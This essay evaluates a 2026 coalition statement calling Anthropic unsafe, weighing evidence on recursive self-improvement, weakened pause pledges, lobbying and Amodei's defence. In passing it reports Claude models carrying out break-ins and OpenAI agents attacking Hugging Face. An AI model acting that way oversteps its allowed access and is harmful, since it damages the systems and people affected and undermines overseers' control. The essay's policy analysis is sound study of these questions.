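The day before Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, a coalition of scientists, campaigners and technology executives published the three-sentence *MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement says Anthropic warns that people might be unable to control self-improving AI and that it could leave too much power in too few hands, "yet races to build it first". It accuses Anthropic of courting investors, employees and the public with its reputation for safety while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its "reckless attempt to amass power".

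The signatories don't name a precaution Anthropic should have taken or a better course it could follow. *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026), from the Brazilian business magazine Exame, points out that they don't ask anything specific of investors either. An assessor can check the factual claims as they stand, but has to propose an alternative to Anthropic's conduct before deciding whether that conduct is reckless.

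### Who organised it, and what each side stands to gain

The Center for AI Safety wrote in its press release *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had "joined" the coalition. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that the Center had led it. The Center is a nonprofit that does research and advocacy on AI risk, and Dan Hendrycks is its director. Its lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, the California bill that Anthropic at first objected to, so the Center has a stake in how people remember that dispute. When xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors, launched in 2023, it named Hendrycks as an adviser.

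About 80 prominent people signed the statement at first, and more than 1,000 had signed within a week. Some signers have an apparent stake in the dispute. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. Mary Rasenberger heads the Authors Guild, which is in dispute with AI companies over the use of books for training. Sarah Gardner co-founded Heat Initiative, one of the nonprofits suing Anthropic. Many others have no obvious stake, including several winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Their independence is valuable, but mathematicians have no special knowledge of Anthropic's lobbying.

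The signatories disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. Geoffrey Irving, who has put the risk of extinction at about 50%, signed, and so did Thomas Dietterich, who refused to answer AI Impacts' survey because he thought it reflected a doomer's perspective. Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development, signed alongside people who want to stop it. Their agreement is better evidence than agreement among allies would be, but they agree about Anthropic's conduct, so it isn't further evidence that AI is dangerous.

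Some critics of the company did not sign the statement. Exame reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought the wording was too strong. Hendrycks said that some organisations agreed privately but feared for their relationships or funding. That may be true, but nobody can check it without knowing which organisations he meant.

Anthropic had far more money at stake than any of its critics. Its offering raised $81.3 billion and valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. A reputation for caution also helps it attract customers and staff. These interests are reasons to check each side's claims, but they don't make any of the claims false.

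### Warning about self-improvement while pursuing it

Anthropic acknowledges both parts of this claim. In an amended prospectus, quoted in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, it says each version of Claude helps build the next. It expects this to compound, "continuously accelerating our pace of development and further strengthening our leadership position". It also warns that using AI to build later models could pose a considerable safety risk, particularly if progress speeds up, and says it believes its safety investments will let it manage that risk.

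The National reports that Max Tegmark contrasts what the company's leaders say in public with what they do "in private". The prospectus is weak evidence for that contrast, because it is a public document that contains both the boast and the warning.

Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at the prices it charges customers, overtook its monthly staff costs, excluding shares, in April 2026. That use grew more than 250-fold between January and September, doubling about once a month, but research doesn't speed up in proportion to AI use. Claude also "leads" only 26% of the company's AI development tasks, a figure that Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, lists among his complaints. Anthropic has therefore not reached recursive self-improvement, but it is trying to. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that recursive self-improvement is the core business plan and that Anthropic will lose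 to its rivals without it.

In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, but he wanted the rest of his plan to apply to the whole industry. The training delay and 14-day wait he announced on 30 November came after the statement. These steps count in Anthropic's favour, but a company can slow down for several weeks and still be trying to finish ahead of its competitors.

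Critics could also cite Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, which reports that the company launched Claude Opus 5.5 after Amodei called on developers to slow the release of new capabilities. This is weak evidence, because the model was presumably almost finished when he said that.

The claim is accurate, then, except that "yet" hints at hypocrisy. A company can consistently warn about a technology and build it if it believes a careless competitor would otherwise lead. It may be wrong about the competitor, but that error in reasoning wouldn't make its warning insincere.

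### The promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. In it, the company promised not to train or release models above certain levels of risk until it had the required safeguards. This promise might have required it to stop while its competitors carried on.

Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, from February 2026. Exame reports that the company now promises to consider a delay if it is in the lead and judges that going ahead would materially increase the risk of catastrophe. It also promises public risk reports every three to six months, outside review in some circumstances, and safety efforts that match or exceed its competitors'.

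If a model turned out to be dangerous and the safeguards weren't ready, the old policy required Anthropic to stop. The new one requires it to consider a delay if it is ahead, but not if it is behind. The promise to stop is weaker in both cases, although the promises about reporting are more demanding.

Anthropic justified the change by saying that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker safeguards might set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, denied that it was a reversal. The new condition follows from the argument from rivals, since a pause does the most good when no careless developer is close behind. But Anthropic decides for itself whether it is ahead and whether the added risk is material. A company under commercial pressure could easily conclude that its lead was too small to require a pause.

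"Quietly" is the weakest word in this claim. Anthropic published the February revision and gave its reasons, and Kaplan discussed it with *Time*. The word better describes an earlier change that Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found in May 2025. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, including detailed tests for warning signs, before it had a model that needed the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards, it had published general thresholds for the fourth level but not the tests. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated". The main version history didn't flag the change, though a marked-up document linked from the same page discussed it.

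### Whose interests the lobbying served

This accusation is hard to check because "self-serving" can mean opposite things. David Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to obtain rules that favour it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, doubted this and thought the company's leaders were sincere. The Center for AI Safety makes nearly the reverse complaint, that Anthropic supports rules it already meets and resists those that would restrain it. People who want less regulation and people who want more could therefore both endorse the accusation.

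The Center says Anthropic resisted SB 1047, New York's RAISE Act and the AEGIS Act. Anthropic's record on SB 1047 is mixed, since the company came round to the amended bill but never formally endorsed it. The Center's accusation about the RAISE Act is not enough by itself, because the Center is a campaigner in the same fight. The amendments Anthropic requested from New York's legislators would be much better evidence.

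Anthropic's public endorsements of AI laws support its side. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reports that the company backed California's SB 53 in 2025, explaining that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Amodei says the company argued for a stronger law than the one that passed. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed Illinois's SB 315, which adds outside audits of whether companies follow their own safety policies. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* calls that law meaningfully stronger than anything before it, but takes the endorsements as a sign that the companies don't expect it to be burdensome, an interpretation that also fits the Center's theory.

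In June 2026 Anthropic urged Congress not to override state laws unless it passed a rigorous federal law, according to HotNews' *Anthropic invocă „riscurile catastrofale” ale inteligenței artificiale*, which relays a Reuters report. By October the company was showing a draft federal bill to a few congressional offices, and somebody leaked it. Critics compared it with the FRONTIER Act, a compromise bill already before Congress. Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, found that the draft had stronger transparency rules than the FRONTIER Act but weaker enforcement and a broader override of state laws. He concluded that the company feared enforcement against itself more than the government's power to control everyone else.

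Two lawyers who study AI regulation disagreed about the draft. Ketan Ramakrishnan called it "astonishingly bad". Charlie Bullock thought it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act in two important ways, because it gave regulators almost no power to write rules and weakened the emergency power to shut a model down. He also offered a reason unrelated to profit for limiting such powers, which is that a president who disliked one AI company could abuse them. Anthropic is already fighting the White House in court over restrictions on military use of its models. The same fear could lead either a selfish company or a public-spirited one to weaken the bill, so the weak enforcement is little evidence of Anthropic's motive.

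Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the draft in a reply reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said that federal law should override state law only narrowly and in return for a strong national standard. The government could ask a court to block a dangerous model that lacked sufficient safeguards. He accepted that parts of the draft needed work and promised to clarify that states would keep an important role, for instance in regulating whether a developer can shut a model down.

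The accusation is fair about the draft but exaggerated as a description of Anthropic's whole record. The draft is good evidence that Anthropic was willing to give up more state law than its public position in June implied. But a company that cared only about itself would probably not have supported outside audits.

### Amodei's answer to Nathan Calvin

Anthropic did not immediately respond when The National asked about the statement. The closest thing to a defence is a reply Amodei posted on X on 21 October, four weeks before the statement appeared. He was replying to Calvin, the chief strategy officer of Encode AI, an advocacy group that was another co-sponsor of SB 1047.

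Calvin had asked what kind of company Anthropic really is and listed nine things, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces. Four concern growth: an in-house chip team, $500 billion of computing deals, Claude's growing role in research and heavy spending to speed that research up. The new scaling policy and a separate, weaker compliance framework that sets no binding rules for internal use concern commitments. The other three are the leaked bill, the comment that "you can't do safety from second place" and a letter to Congress about the break-ins by Claude models. In the letter, Anthropic called the break-ins "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back.

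Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the bill, the comment and the letter better. He defended the two policy changes as necessary for flexibility, and said the growth was ordinary business that predated his September call for a slower pace. This answers the charge of inconsistency reasonably well, but it is a poor answer to the charge of racing, because the critics object to the ordinary business itself. The spending may also make it harder for Anthropic to stop. Mowshowitz puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, about 12 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Revenue is growing, and the company may be able to cancel or resell some of that capacity, but a long halt would be expensive.

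Amodei then listed nine decisions that he said had been commercially costly and good for safety. He gave the most detail about Mythos. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February but didn't release them to everyone until June, when it had better protection against their use for hacking. Until then, it gave access only to a few partners that defend computer systems. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," Amodei wrote. He added that biologists joke about how strict the company's biological safeguards are, and that competitors use this to win customers.

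The list also includes the dispute with the Pentagon and Anthropic's contribution of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. The Pentagon dispute is one of the easiest items to verify, because the other party is hostile and the case is in court. The dispute is strong evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept a serious loss on principle.

But most of these decisions don't answer the accusation about self-improvement. Holding Mythos back from the public reduces misuse, but it doesn't by itself limit what Anthropic's researchers do with Claude. The cost of the company's internal use of Claude overtook its staff costs in April, during that delay. Refusing to sell to Chinese firms and supporting export controls cost Anthropic sales, but they also slow its competitors. Amodei has shown that Anthropic isn't simply maximising profit, but a critic could accept that without changing their mind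 about the race.

He doesn't deny the race either. He calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which a company raises everyone's standards by showing that it can build AI responsibly, and he says this works much better from the frontier. The scaling policy is his best example, because other developers published their own versions after Anthropic did. By July 2026, reviewers had found that Anthropic and three of its competitors had weakened or dropped promises to pause. If the others were following Anthropic, it should expect some of the blame, because it claims credit when they copy its promises. The reviewers' finding doesn't prove that they were.

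### What "safe" means

The organisers introduce the statement by saying that Anthropic portrays itself as an "AI safety company". The statement then denies that Anthropic is a "safe AI company". A company can be the first without being the second, because safety work can itself be dangerous, as bomb disposal is.

If a safe company is one that can reliably control what it is trying to build, Anthropic is not one. Evan Hubinger, its head of alignment science, admitted in a post that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence, and wrote that it was "trying its best" but "not clearly on track to" have one (CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes the post in full). Presumably no other developer aiming for superintelligence meets this standard either, so it gives no reason to single Anthropic out.

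Anthropic does better if "safe" means more careful than competitors, since it came first in both independent ratings. But it isn't ahead on everything. CBS News reports that Anthropic had not shared its Mythos 5.1 model with security bodies outside the United States, while Britain's AI Security Institute had tested OpenAI's Astra before release.

Measured against its earlier promises, Anthropic's written safety commitments have weakened. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute instead judges the company by the harm its existing products cause, and thinks it has always fallen short by concentrating on future catastrophes. People have already used Claude to commit fraud and steal Mexican government data, but those harms are little evidence about whether the company risks a catastrophe.

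The complaint about "safety branding" is true but proves little. Sincere and cynical companies alike would advertise their safety work to recruits and investors, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The prospectus also fits the complaint rather badly, since Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down its willingness to pay for safety in it.

The phrase "amass power" is about motive. Mowshowitz finds that the founders will largely control Anthropic through a special class of shares, and that together with employees they can overrule the trust meant to protect its mission. This shows that the founders want to keep control of a very powerful company. They could want this because they like power or because they don't trust shareholders with AI.

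### The findings, claim by claim

The percentages below are judgements about how likely each claim is to be true, and another assessor could reasonably choose different ones.

| Claim | Best evidence for | Best evidence against | Confidence | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic warns of self-improving AI and races to build it | It tells investors that Claude accelerates its development and strengthens its lead | It delayed a training run and wants rules to slow the industry | 95% | Internal AI research slowing for many months while competitors speed up |
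| It weakened its safety pledges | It dropped the promise to pause alone | It promised more reporting and outside review | 95% | Binding commitments that would stop it in the same situations |
| It did so quietly | The main version history didn't flag the change found in 2025 | It published the February revision with its reasons | 30% | Records of an effort to avoid attention |
| In its lobbying, it put its own interests ahead of safety | The draft bill overrides state laws and has weak enforcement | It backed SB 53 and outside audits in Illinois | 60% for the draft, 35% for the whole record | Letters to legislators, or the revised draft |
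| It can't yet control the AI it is trying to build | Its head of alignment science says there is no plan for superintelligence | Current models appear to pose a low risk | 95% | A safety case for superintelligence that hostile experts accept |
| It is less careful than its main competitors | It withheld Mythos 5.1 from foreign testers | It leads both independent ratings | 15% | Comparable incident rates and inspections at every company |
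| It seeks power beyond what its mission needs | The founders can overrule the trust, with employees' support | It asks for a law that could block its own models | 25% | Its response to a law or treaty that would cost it the lead |

### Which moral premises make it "reckless"

Two people could accept every row of this table and still disagree about whether Anthropic is being reckless. Awareness is the easiest part of recklessness to establish here, because the company describes the danger in its own prospectus. The risk would also be substantial by most published estimates. But the statement contains no argument that the risk is unjustified, so readers have to supply a moral premise to decide whether it is.

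Holly Elmore, a signatory who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, openly states her premise that it is wrong for anyone to build superintelligence without scientific consensus on its safety and the public's consent (Elmore, in *Anthropic delenda est*). On that premise, Anthropic's course is reckless even if it is more careful than OpenAI. The same applies to every competitor trying to build superintelligence.

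Someone who judges a company by its effect on the total risk can reach the opposite verdict. If Anthropic's departure would raise the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 10.5% (the invented figures used earlier), this person would want Anthropic to stay. Elmore would still say that it has no right to take part in imposing the 10% risk. If Anthropic's departure would lower the risk, both would condemn the company.

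Albergotti describes a similar disagreement between Liron Shapira and Rob Miles, two AI safety commentators. Shapira accepted that Anthropic's staff are genuinely concerned about alignment, but he called the company arguably the worst offender in making alignment look solvable, because its example makes building AI seem acceptable for everybody. Miles thought Anthropic was well placed to handle the safety problem, but that it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence.

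The argument from rivals doesn't justify Anthropic pulling further ahead than necessary, even for a reader who cares only about total risk. The prospectus's promise of an ever stronger "leadership position" is therefore the most damaging evidence in the case. Anthropic could answer that it struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter and needs to move fast just to keep up. Plans showing how large a lead it wants, and what it would do with one, would help settle this.

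A third premise is that companies must keep safety promises that other people relied on. Employees who joined because of the 2023 policy, for example, could fairly feel misled. That makes Anthropic somewhat untrustworthy, but breaking a promise is reckless only if it exposes people to an unjustified risk.

### The same questions for OpenAI

OpenAI also warns that superintelligence could escape human control and has treated recursive self-improvement by March 2028 as a goal, so the claim about racing applies to it at least as strongly. Reviewers found that it, too, had weakened its promises to pause. Its lobbying record is also mixed, since it opposed SB 1047 but endorsed Illinois's audits. It ranks below Anthropic in the independent ratings and missed several warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face, so the case that it is careless is stronger than the case against Anthropic. It deserves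 credit for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra and for letting the British government test Astra before release. If Anthropic is reckless on Elmore's premise, so is OpenAI. The excuse that a less careful company would replace Anthropic is harder to extend to OpenAI, which may be that less careful company. The organisers single out Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself" as a safety company, which is a reason to hold it to its word but not evidence that it is more dangerous than OpenAI.
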